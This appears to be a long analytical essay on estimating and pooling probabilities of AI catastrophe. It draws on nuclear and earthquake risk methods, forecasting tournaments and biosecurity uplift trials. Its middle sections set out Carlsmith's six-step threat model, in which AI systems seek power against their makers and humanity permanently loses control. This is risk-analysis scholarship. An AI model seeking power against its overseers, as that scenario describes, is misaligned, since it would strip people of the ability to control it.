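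Underestimating the probability of a rare event does not noticeably hurt a forecaster's score until the event happens. Suppose a cautious forecaster says 1% and a bolder one says 1 in a million. Each time such an event does not happen, the bolder forecaster's log score is about 0.01 better. If one does happen, the bolder forecaster scores −13.8 and the cautious one −4.6. That difference of 9.2 cancels the gains from about 900 events that did not happen. A forecaster who had said 0% would score negative infinity and could never recover. The Brier score penalizes the miss much less, because its worst possible value is 1. The bolder forecaster would do worse by only 0.02, which the gains from about 200 non-events would offset.

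Narayanan and Kapoor infer that forecasters who are unsure of a risk should state the higher end of their range to avoid that penalty. In a footnote, they specify that the incentive is to state the average of the range. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right should say about 0.5%. That is about 50 times the lower figure and half the higher one, but it is also the person's overall probability, so the incentive does not inflate an honest estimate. In any case, scoring can discourage bad forecasts only of disasters that leave survivors, such as epidemics and large cyberattacks.

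### From underestimated progress to underestimated danger

The engineers' ranges were too narrow, and their errors mostly understated the danger. Forecasters' errors about AI progress have also often fallen on one side, at least among superforecasters and academic experts, but their ranges were not clearly too narrow. More importantly, the forecasters were wrong about test scores, while NASA's managers were wrong about the probability of disaster.

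The probability of AI catastrophe by a given date is roughly the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives by that date, multiplied by the chance that it then causes the catastrophe. Underestimating progress makes the first number too low, but how much that matters depends on the date. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Raising that to 100% would increase their estimate of catastrophe by 2100 by only a ninth, unless they also decided that earlier arrival would leave too little time to make AI safe.

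Underestimating the chance of AGI could make estimates of catastrophe by 2030 far too low. In 2022 the tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If AGI does exist by then, a superforecaster who multiplied that 1% by the chance that AGI leads to disaster would have started from a number 100 times too low.

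In one biosecurity study, most forecasters underestimated AI progress, which by the experts' own reasoning meant underestimating the danger too. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match the best of several teams of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but tests by the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. An expert who stood by both figures should therefore have raised the estimate about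 fivefold.

A later experiment casts doubt on that reasoning. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and half could use the internet and language models from mid-2025, some without their usual safeguards. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters what share of each group would finish the three core tasks:

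| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected the language models to help a great deal in the trial, but the models gave no detectable help. The superforecasters came closest, but even they predicted that the models would double the success rate. After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%, counting only outbreaks that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best had started at 0.18%, slightly below the group as a whole.

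The percentages correspond to five successful novices in the internet group and four in the group with language models. Four successes out of 77 is far too few for a true rate of 27%, so the forecasters were wrong about these models. But with only nine successes across both groups, the trial could not rule out a modest benefit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports the trial, also found that the models helped people grow cells in fewer attempts and less time. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching than by reading.

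The two biology studies point in opposite directions because they measured different things. A model that can answer a virologist's questions may still be unable to teach a beginner to keep cells alive. Experts expected AI to pass the written test later than it did, and they overestimated what such ability would let novices do. These errors could partly cancel in an estimate of epidemic risk, but no one knows by how much, so the failed benchmark forecasts do not justify multiplying everyone's estimate of danger by a fixed factor.

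Respondents to the 2025 survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high that year, and it did. Epoch AI treats this as an underestimate of risk. But a high rating records the company's judgement about what a model could help someone do, and OpenAI could reach that judgement without anyone having caused harm.

A repeat of the laboratory trial would be a better test, partly because it is much closer to actual harm than a programming test is. After seeing the first results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study predicted that 7% of novices with language models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The middle half of their forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%. If a quarter of novices succeeded, almost every forecaster would have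 given too low a figure and too narrow a range.

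## What widening an individual range does to the estimate

Someone who widens their range may also have to change the estimate in the middle of it. Whether the estimate moves, and in which direction, depends on how close it is to zero and what kind of average it is.

Suppose an analyst thinks a plant melts down 1, 10 or 100 times per million years, with each rate equally likely. The median, the rate with as much probability above it as below, is 10. The mean, the average of the rates weighted by their probabilities, is 37. The analyst then learns about the engineers' record and widens the list to 0.1, 10 and 1,000. The median is still 10, but the mean rises to 337, because the low rate fell by only 0.9 while the high one rose by 900. The mean gives the number of meltdowns to expect over many years and plants, and regulators tend to compare it with a limit.

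### Small risks

Engineers often describe uncertainty about a small rate with a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve drawn over the logarithm of the rate. The true rate is then as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it. The width of the curve depends on R, the ratio of the 95th percentile (which the true rate has only a 5% chance of exceeding) to the median:

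mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln R / 1.645

The number 1.645 is how many standard deviations separate the middle of a bell curve from its 95th percentile. For a median of 1 in 100,000 a year, the formula gives:

| R | 90% range, per year | Mean ÷ median | Mean, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 20,000 | 1.6 | 1 in 62,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 38,000 |
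| 30 | 1 in 3 million to 1 in 3,300 | 8.5 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 1 in 2,000 |

Raising R from 10 to 100 makes the mean about 19 times higher, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about pipes or pumps. The Reactor Safety Study put an uncertainty factor of 5 around its estimate of 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. If that estimate was a median, the mean was about 1 in 12,000. With a factor of 50, the mean would have been about 1 in 1,200.

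The increase comes from a very small part of the curve. At R = 100, half of the mean comes from rates above 1 in 40 a year, though the analyst gives only about a 1 in 400 chance that the true rate is that high. Experience can rule out such rates. If the rate were 1 in 40 a year, American reactors would have had less than a 1% chance of avoiding a meltdown in the roughly 200 reactor-years before the Reactor Safety Study. An operating record therefore limits how far widening the range can raise the mean, but nobody has a similar record for AI systems more capable than people.

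### Estimates of 5%, 50% and 95%

A lognormal distribution doesn't suit a probability as large as 5%, because with R = 100 the 95th percentile would be 500%. The usual remedy is to draw the bell curve over the logarithm of the odds instead. Odds of 1 to 19 correspond to 5%, and however far the odds rise or fall, the probability stays between 0 and 100%. R now measures how many times higher the odds are at the 95th percentile than at the median. No simple formula gives the mean here, but a numerical calculation does:

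| Median | 90% range, R = 10 | Mean, R = 10 | 90% range, R = 100 | Mean, R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% to 34% | 9.4% | 0.05% to 84% | 19% |
| 50% | 9% to 91% | 50% | 1% to 99% | 50% |
| 95% | 66% to 99.5% | 91% | 16% to 99.95% | 81% |

Widening the range around a probability estimate moves the mean toward 50%, because there is more room on that side. The mean rises for an estimate of 5%, falls for one of 95%, and stays the same for one of 50%. The engineers' experience that honest uncertainty makes a danger look worse therefore applies only to people who give low probabilities of AI catastrophe.

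Widening the range also has a smaller effect when the median estimate is higher. Going from R = 10 to R = 100 multiplies the mean by 19 when the median is 1 in 100,000, but only doubles it when the median is 5%.

Widening everyone's range by the same factor would also reduce the ratio between their means. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimates of extinction by 2100 were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, about eight times as high. If a superforecaster and an expert each treated their group's figure as the median of a range with R = 100, their means would be about 5% and 15%, and the expert's would be three times as high.

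If people kept widening their ranges without limit, their estimates would all end up at 50%, because nearly all the probability would lie close to 0% or 100%, split evenly between the two. Someone who began at 5% and widened out of modesty would end up with a much more alarming forecast. An extremely wide range commits a person to a large chance that catastrophe is nearly certain, so it is not a neutral way to express ignorance and needs evidence as much as a narrow range does.

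### Which number stays fixed

All of these calculations held the median fixed. One could equally hold the mean fixed, and widening the range would then lower the median. With the mean at 5%, the median is 2.3% when R = 10 and about 0.4% when R = 100. The same advice to be less confident can therefore lead one person to put the average risk at 19% and another to conclude that the risk is more likely than not below 0.5%.

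For an event that can happen only once, the mean is usually the right number to use. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9% should bet as if it were 5%. If they later change the two possibilities to 0% and 10%, their range is wider but they should still bet at 5%. AI Impacts asks AI researchers for one probability of extinction, which is closest to asking for this mean. A researcher who answers 5% after properly considering the bad possibilities has already counted them, so raising the answer to 19% would count them twice.

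Many people who say 5% probably haven't averaged over a range of possible risk levels. They may have pictured the most plausible future and estimated the risk in it, in which case 5% is closer to a median than a mean, and widening the range should raise the estimate. The surveys don't show which method a respondent used. Estimators can check their own figure by listing several possible levels of risk, giving each a probability, and calculating the average.

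### A risk built from six steps

Estimators who break the risk into steps show more of their reasoning. The best-known example is by Joe Carlsmith, who wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He first published the argument in April 2021. It has six steps, all to happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

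| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and outperforms the best people at tasks such as research, hacking or strategy | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power against their makers' wishes than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
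| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip one of the steps. When he used low values for every step, the total was about 1%, and when he used high values, it was about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate was now above 10%.

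Modest differences at each step produce that forty-fold range. Six steps that average 46% give about 1%, and six that average 86% give about 40%. But if the errors at each step are independent, they would seldom all be too low or all be too high, so a range built from six low values and six high ones is too wide. When he sampled the steps at random instead, the range narrowed, though he warned that this method misses some of the ways the steps are related.

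Correlated errors can change the total a great deal. Suppose making AI safe is equally likely to be hard or easy. Each of two steps towards disaster has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step taken alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 25%. But once the first step has happened, making AI safe is probably hard, so the second step has an 82% chance and the true total is 41%. With six such steps the true total is 27%, while multiplying six 50%s gives less than 2%. Multiplying works if the estimator updates each step's probability to reflect that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith lists failing to do this as one danger of his method. Another is reluctance to give any step a very high probability, which lowers the total more as steps are added.

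He tried to guard against this by rewriting the argument with three steps, and again as a list of ways things could go well, and got about the same total. But he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so the agreement is a weak check. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the framing may bias people towards low estimates, because it focuses on avoiding catastrophe when it should focus on reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If safety required six things to go right and each had a 90% chance, the chance of failure would be 47%. Multiplying lowers the estimated probability of whichever outcome is assumed to require every step. Most of the dispute over Carlsmith's estimate is about whether that outcome should be disaster or safety, and widening the range on each step does not resolve it.

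### How an essay got from 18.7% to 1.6%

Bates, a health economist, used Carlsmith's steps in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a Future Fund contest, to argue that the risk looks much smaller when uncertainty is treated properly. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginally expert. The questions dropped the 2070 deadline, assumed that AGI is invented, and left out disasters that people deliberately cause with AI. Multiplying the average answers to the questions gave a risk of 18.7%.

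Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, a computer randomly picked a respondent's answer to each of the six questions, choosing separately each time, and multiplied the six answers. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. One very low answer makes the whole product small, and high answers can't offset it because even an answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged. Bates summarized the results as 1.6% but said the whole distribution mattered more than any single figure.

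Bates's summary figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, an unusual kind of average that Rasmussen's team had used for the control rods. The ordinary average of the same results was 9.65%. When a program picks the answers independently, the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the answers' ordinary averages, apart from sampling luck, however widely the answers vary. So the uncertainty about each step did not lower the ordinary average. Bates had also used the geometric method for each question when calculating the 18.7%, which made that figure higher than ordinary averages would have, because most of the answers were well above 50%. Both the fall from 18.7% to 9.65% and the fall from 9.65% to 1.6% come from changing the kind of average.

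The ordinary average is the right one for estimating how likely the disaster is. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a group of people faces a 0.1% risk or a 19.9% risk. Their overall risk is 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.6%. If a thousand groups were in this position, about 100 would suffer the disaster, whereas the geometric mean implies only 16. There is a better case for using the geometric mean to combine several people's forecasts of one event. Bates's numbers do come from several people, but how to combine their forecasts is a separate question from how one person should average over their own doubts.

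The low figure was also fragile, rising to about 7% when Bates left out the most extreme answers. Bates listed other weaknesses: the survey reached only people already interested in the subject, only one published model of the steps was available, and the method was "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", because picking each answer from a different person breaks any link between the answers.

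Bates's central claim holds up better than the 1.6% figure. If the answers represent real uncertainty, the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. The mean can still be near 10%, because a minority of very dangerous possibilities accounts for most of it. Bates concluded that funders should spend more on finding out whether we live in a low-risk or high-risk world. Research could reveal this if the spread in the answers reflects undiscovered facts, but there may be nothing to discover if it only reflects how differently 42 people interpret a question.

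### When the argument itself may be wrong

Widening a range does not deal with model failure. For that, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the same weighting that the Lewis group set out for rival models. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A risk study supplies only one of these numbers, P(X|A), which is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose a study's estimate is one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the study's estimate.

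A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Physicists also get their models wrong when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7.

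Their main example is the particle collider, a machine that smashes particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that one might create a black hole, or strange matter, a hypothetical substance that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, physicists estimated the strange-matter risk at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation, reasoning that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying stars. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the physicists were estimating.

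Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument after the collider had been running for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. After correcting for this, they put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit. The danger can therefore be as small as an argument claims even if the argument is flawed, and the formula allows for this because P(X|not A) may itself be tiny.

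For the larger collider at CERN, physicists relied on several arguments, each of which would still hold if the others failed. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. Any that didn't should keep an electric charge, and if such holes were dangerous, similar ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it long ago. If even that was wrong, dangerous black holes would already have consumed dense stars. Ord and colleagues praise this design but still ask how safe it makes the collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the machine, and the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the black-hole analysis, had spoken of probabilities below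 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That figure assumes the physics is right, and the chance that the physicists made a mistake is far larger.

The correction is justified only when there is reason to think the catastrophe is more likely if the estimate is wrong. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who has one ticket in a lottery with a billion players. The lottery may be rigged, but nobody has reason to think it is rigged for Bob, so his chance stays at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues reply similarly to the worry that their formula would forbid dropping a pencil, saying that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world.

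The formula changes an estimate of 10% much less. With the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the total must lie between 9.99% and 10.09%, whether a flawed argument would mean certain safety or certain catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the related policy point that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are very far from tiny, so taking them seriously is not open to the objection that worrying about tiny probabilities of enormous harm would prohibit almost everything.

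Arguments about AI are much more likely to be flawed than a physicist's calculation. If an estimator gives 10% but sees a 30% chance that the reasoning is wrong, the adjusted estimate depends on how high the risk would be in that case. A 2% risk brings the total down to 7.6%, and a 40% risk brings it up to 19%. Carlsmith wrote that he would feel "a *lot* less worried" if one of his steps turned out to be false, which suggests the lower figure, although he also warned that catastrophe could come by other routes. Either way, the estimate changes by less than a factor of two, whereas the one-in-a-billion estimate changed by a factor of a thousand.

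The estimates that change a lot are the lowest and highest on the list. Huang's 0% chance of disaster by 2030 can only be conditional on his assumptions being right. LeCun put the risk of human extinction below 0.01%. If he allowed a 5% chance that his reasoning is wrong and a 2% risk of extinction in that case, his total would be 0.11%, at least eleven times his original figure. One version of Yampolskiy's estimate puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 99.999999%. If he allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance that his argument is wrong and an even chance of avoiding catastrophe in that case, the probability of avoiding it would rise from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 2,000.

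## How to combine experts who disagree

A government that has one decision to make may consult ten experts and get ten different probabilities of AI catastrophe, even if each expert has allowed for mistakes in their own argument. One possible lesson from engineering is to treat the spread of these estimates as a measure of how little anyone knows. The government could then use the whole range or combine the estimates into one by a fixed rule.

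Pooling experts' estimates can preserve their disagreement or erase it, depending on the method. The ten people who estimated dam failures at anything from 1 to 512 per 100,000 dam-years each gave a narrow range. A regulator who thinks each of them equally likely to be right would average their probability distributions, which gives a pooled 90% range of about 1 to 512. Averaging the ten lower ends and the ten upper ends on a logarithmic scale instead gives a range of 17 to 30, which is about as narrow as any one person's and contains none of the ten estimates.

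Pooling single probabilities, which are all that most AI estimators give, always produces another single probability, which shows no sign that anyone disagreed.

### The same estimates under different rules

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant's final estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the median sceptic's was 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of these two estimates is about 10%.

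The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25 and 0.12% becomes about 0.0012. Multiply the odds, take the square root, and convert back:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, and 0.0173 / 1.0173 ≈ 1.7%

The two answers differ by a factor of six, although neither person has changed their mind about AI. An ordinary average would be 1.7% only if the concerned person got about 8% of the weight and the sceptic 92%.

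The median is the middle value when the estimates are in order. With only two estimates it equals the arithmetic mean, so a larger group shows the differences better. Suppose five people give 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%:

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 23% | 5% | 6.1% |
| The highest person says 99%, not 90% | 25% | 5% | 9.6% |
| The lowest person says 1 in a million, not 0.1% | 23% | 5% | 1.6% |

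The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the high estimates and hardly at all on how small the low ones are. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extreme estimates at both ends, and if one person says exactly 0%, as Huang did about 2030, it falls to zero whatever the others say. The median does not change when the highest or lowest estimates become more extreme. This is useful if those estimates are careless, but it discards important information if one of them is right.

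Real surveys show the same effect. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean was more than three times the median, and a newspaper could report either as the profession's estimate.

### What each average assumes

The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one expert has the right model of the world and nobody can tell which. It is the weighted average that the Lewis group recommended for rival models, with the weights set equal. Arithmetic means also add up across different causes of extinction. Suppose the concerned person and the sceptic each put a further 1% on extinction through nuclear war, as a separate outcome. With arithmetic means, the pooled risks from AI and from war sum to the pooled risk from either. With geometric means of odds, the pooled risks are 1.7% and 1%, which sum to 2.7%, but pooling the two people's totals gives 5.2%.

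The geometric mean of odds gives the same answer whether the analyst pools the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. If both people agree that some test result is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, each should double their odds. The geometric mean then gives 3.4% either way. The arithmetic mean gives 18.3% if the analyst pools first and 16.8% if the two people update first. An analyst can remove this discrepancy by giving more weight to whoever better predicted the test result, but that requires knowing what each of them expected.

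Forecasting research also gives some support to the geometric mean of odds. Ville Satopää and colleagues reported in 2014 that a rule based on it beat several common alternatives on 69 geopolitical questions answered by more than 1,300 people. Their rule then moved the pooled estimate further from 50%, on the assumption that each forecaster has some information the others lack. That adjustment is hard to justify for AI catastrophe, because the main arguments are public. Geopolitical questions also include few events with a true probability near 0.12%, where the choice of rule matters most.

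The median requires the weakest assumptions about the experts' skill. It gives a sensible answer as long as fewer than half of them are wildly wrong in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians for its panel. These summarize a typical member's view reasonably well, but they are a poor guide to the chance of disaster if that member has missed something that a minority has seen.

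All of these rules work better when the experts bring different information. Clemen and Winkler (1999) say the motive for using several experts is to get as much information as possible. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* names dependence between forecasters as one of the main obstacles to combining their forecasts. None of the averages can reveal an error that everyone in the group shares.

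### Weighting experts by their test scores

Giving experts equal weight is hard to defend when some are much better than others. Cooke's method weights experts' answers based on how well they score on separate test questions.

An expert answers each test question with a low, a middle and a high value, and the low and high values mark a 90% range. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value. Suppose Anna's counts are 1, 8, 10 and 1, and Ben's are 5, 5, 4 and 6. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Anna's score is about 0.97 and Ben's is about 0.00001.

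The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, so that experts can't earn a high weight just by giving very wide ranges. Experts' information scores usually differ by a small factor, while their calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands. Ben would therefore get almost no weight, however precise his answers were. Experts who score below a cut-off get none. The pooled result is a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' distributions.

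Governments have used the method for serious decisions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) say it was a key aid to decisions during the volcanic eruption on Montserrat, and list uses in aviation safety, public health and the earthquake resistance of utilities. To check the method, researchers set the weights using some of the test questions and score the pooled answers on the rest. Performance weights have usually beaten equal weights in these checks. But the checks mostly measure accuracy on the test questions, because the quantity the government wanted to know often stays unknown. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, also had some reservations about using test questions to judge experts.

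Weighting experts by their scores on test questions is hard to apply to AI catastrophe because it is difficult to find questions that test the right skill. The method suits quantities that can take a range of values, such as a failure rate. *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, in Resources, describes the usual engineering exercise, in which about ten carefully chosen experts estimate such quantities and their answers go into a numerical model. Extinction by 2100 is a yes-or-no event with no such model behind it. An analyst could still test AI experts on benchmark scores, revenue or computing power, but in the 2022 tournament accuracy on such questions was almost unrelated to estimates of long-run risk. If the concerned and sceptical groups score about equally, they get about equal weights and the pooled estimate stays near 10%.

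Scores may be more useful for parts of the problem. Someone who breaks the risk into steps, as Carlsmith did, could weight people's forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive by how well they have predicted AI progress. Results like those of the laboratory trial with novices could be used to test judgements about harm as well. Giving all the weight to the people who predicted that trial best would have lowered the group's estimated probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 by two-fifths. For AI takeover, though, the sceptics and the concerned group disagreed mainly about what would happen once AI was powerful, and no test question with a known answer closely resembles that.

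### The procedure for earthquakes at nuclear sites

In the 1980s the NRC and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, each sponsored a large study of how often strong earthquakes would shake nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Big earthquakes are rare there, so both studies relied on panels of experts, and their results differed significantly. The two sponsors and the US Department of Energy then funded a seven-member committee, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), to work out how such studies should handle disagreement. Robert Budnitz, who had been a member of the Lewis group, chaired it. The committee's procedure is also known as SSHAC.

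In *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (1998), Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues concluded that studies of the same hazard often reach different results because of how people ran them rather than because of technical disagreements. Earlier studies had given experts too little time face to face. In some, people had confused the job of defending a theory with the job of judging it, and sponsors had sometimes fixed the formula for combining the experts' answers before any expert had answered.

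The committee's main idea was to change what experts are asked to agree on. When the science is unsettled, experts struggle to agree on a single value or on one probability distribution for it. They might instead agree that a combined distribution fairly represents the views of their panel, or of the whole informed scientific community. The committee aimed for agreement about the community's views, which it thought was potentially the easiest kind to reach. For example, two geologists who disagree about whether a fault is active can both accept that a third of their colleagues think it is.

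In the most elaborate version, a small team runs a series of workshops. Outside scientists argue for their own theories, and panel members must evaluate all of them. Listeners must be able to explain an argument back to the person who made it. Each panel member then gives their own estimate and, separately, their estimate of what the informed community as a whole would say. The team combines these estimates, takes responsibility for the result and must defend it.

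The committee prefers to weight experts equally, but only if they are equally informed and credible, and either fully independent or about equally dependent on one another. People with similar training are never fully independent, so the workshops aim for equal dependence by giving everyone the same data, models and arguments. This makes equal weights fairer but also makes shared mistakes more likely.

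An earlier study had included an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the standard scale, meaning total destruction, would occur throughout the northeastern United States. In a panel of five, equal weighting would give that opinion a fifth of the weight. Budnitz and colleagues would ask the panel how many other specialists agree. If none out of a hundred do, the team can give the opinion a weight of one in a hundred. For an AI panel in which four people say 1% and one says 99%, reducing the weight of the 99% estimate in this way would cut the arithmetic mean from about 21% to about 2%.

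The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) ask analysts to capture "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", whereas the committee originally referred to the views of the informed community. Under the newer wording, the number of scientists who hold a view matters less, since a view that few hold may still be defensible. Independent reviewers follow the project throughout and must confirm in writing that the analysts considered the relevant evidence without bias and captured the range. After the Fukushima accident, American nuclear plant operators used the SSHAC procedure to re-evaluate their earthquake hazards, and analysts have applied it in countries including Canada, Switzerland and Japan.

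### Who would decide which AI views are defensible

Budnitz and colleagues thought their principles applied well beyond earthquakes, and named climate change as an example. Parts of the SSHAC procedure would clearly help with AI. In the 2023 collaboration, each side could already summarise the other's arguments, but the gap between them barely closed. The SSHAC procedure doesn't need the two sides to move closer together. LeCun and Hinton might both accept a statement that informed estimates of the probability of extinction run from below 0.01% to above 50%, with most AI researchers somewhere between.

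Getting the two sides on AI to agree on which views belong in the range would be harder. Geologists who disagree about a fault mostly agree about what would count as evidence, such as trenches, old earthquake records and ground measurements. The two sides on AI disagree about that too, since the sceptics wanted demonstrations and the concerned group reasoned partly from the extinctions that humans had caused. A reviewer who demands data would find many high estimates indefensible, while one who wants a reason to think that people could control something far more capable than themselves would find many low estimates indefensible.

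It is also unclear whether the informed community means people who build AI systems, people who study their safety, forecasters with good records, or historians and economists who study how societies absorb new technology. The committee's test for an outlier gives different results for each group. About a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey put the risk at 25% or more, so a panel member who says 25% would agree with many AI researchers but almost no superforecasters.

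A government could appoint two teams through different bodies and have each choose its own experts and reviewers. If the teams' ranges matched, the choice of people would matter less than critics feared. If they didn't, the difference would measure how far the answer depends on who appoints the team, which can't be measured with a single study. The government should also choose its pooling rule before seeing any estimates, even though the committee disliked rigid formulas. For earthquakes, nobody could gain much by picking a formula afterwards, but for AI the choice can change the result sixfold, and both companies and their critics would know which rule favours them.

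### The case against combining

Some specialists think analysts should usually not combine experts' estimates. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, argues that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If seven of ten scientists prefer one theory, that may reflect where they trained or which theory is older, but an average with equal weights would give the theory a 70% chance of being true.

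In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based on his 2014 paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan advises showing the range of expert judgements without combining them. If the experts have very different models of the science, he says, the combined distribution may not adequately represent anyone's judgement. He adds that analysts should definitely not combine distributions that will feed into a non-linear model, one whose output doesn't change in proportion to its input.

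Suppose a town has a 5-metre flood wall, and one hydrologist expects the water to crest at 2 metres while another expects 6. The average forecast, 4 metres, is below the top of the wall, but if each hydrologist is equally likely to be right, the town has an even chance of flooding. Averaging forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive can mislead in the same way. If one expert expects it in 2030 and another in 2100, a plan built around 2065 will be far too late if the first is right and needlessly early if the second is.

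Pooling estimates of the probability of a single event is less open to this objection. A government that gives each side an even chance of being right should act as if the risk were 10%, even though nobody on either side believes it is 10%. Keith objects that the government has no good reason to give them even chances.

The alternative is to report the estimates as a set, each with the reasoning behind it, and see which decisions depend on who is right. Suppose a regulator counts the disaster as a loss of 1,000 units and must choose one of two safeguards. A cheap one costs 0.5 and halves the risk. An expensive one costs 30 and removes 90% of it. The table shows the expected loss each prevents, minus its cost:

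| Risk without safeguards | Cheap safeguard | Expensive safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptic) | +0.1 | −29 |
| 1.7% (geometric mean of odds) | +8 | −15 |
| 10% (arithmetic mean) | +50 | +60 |
| 20% (concerned) | +99.5 | +150 |

The cheap safeguard is worthwhile on every expert's estimate, so the regulator can adopt it without resolving the disagreement. The expensive one is worth buying only if the concerned side has a fair chance of being right, and the two pooling rules lead to opposite decisions about it. A report that gave only one pooled figure would hide this from decision-makers. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a paper on river restoration, similarly suggests using differing expert judgements to see how each affects the assessment.

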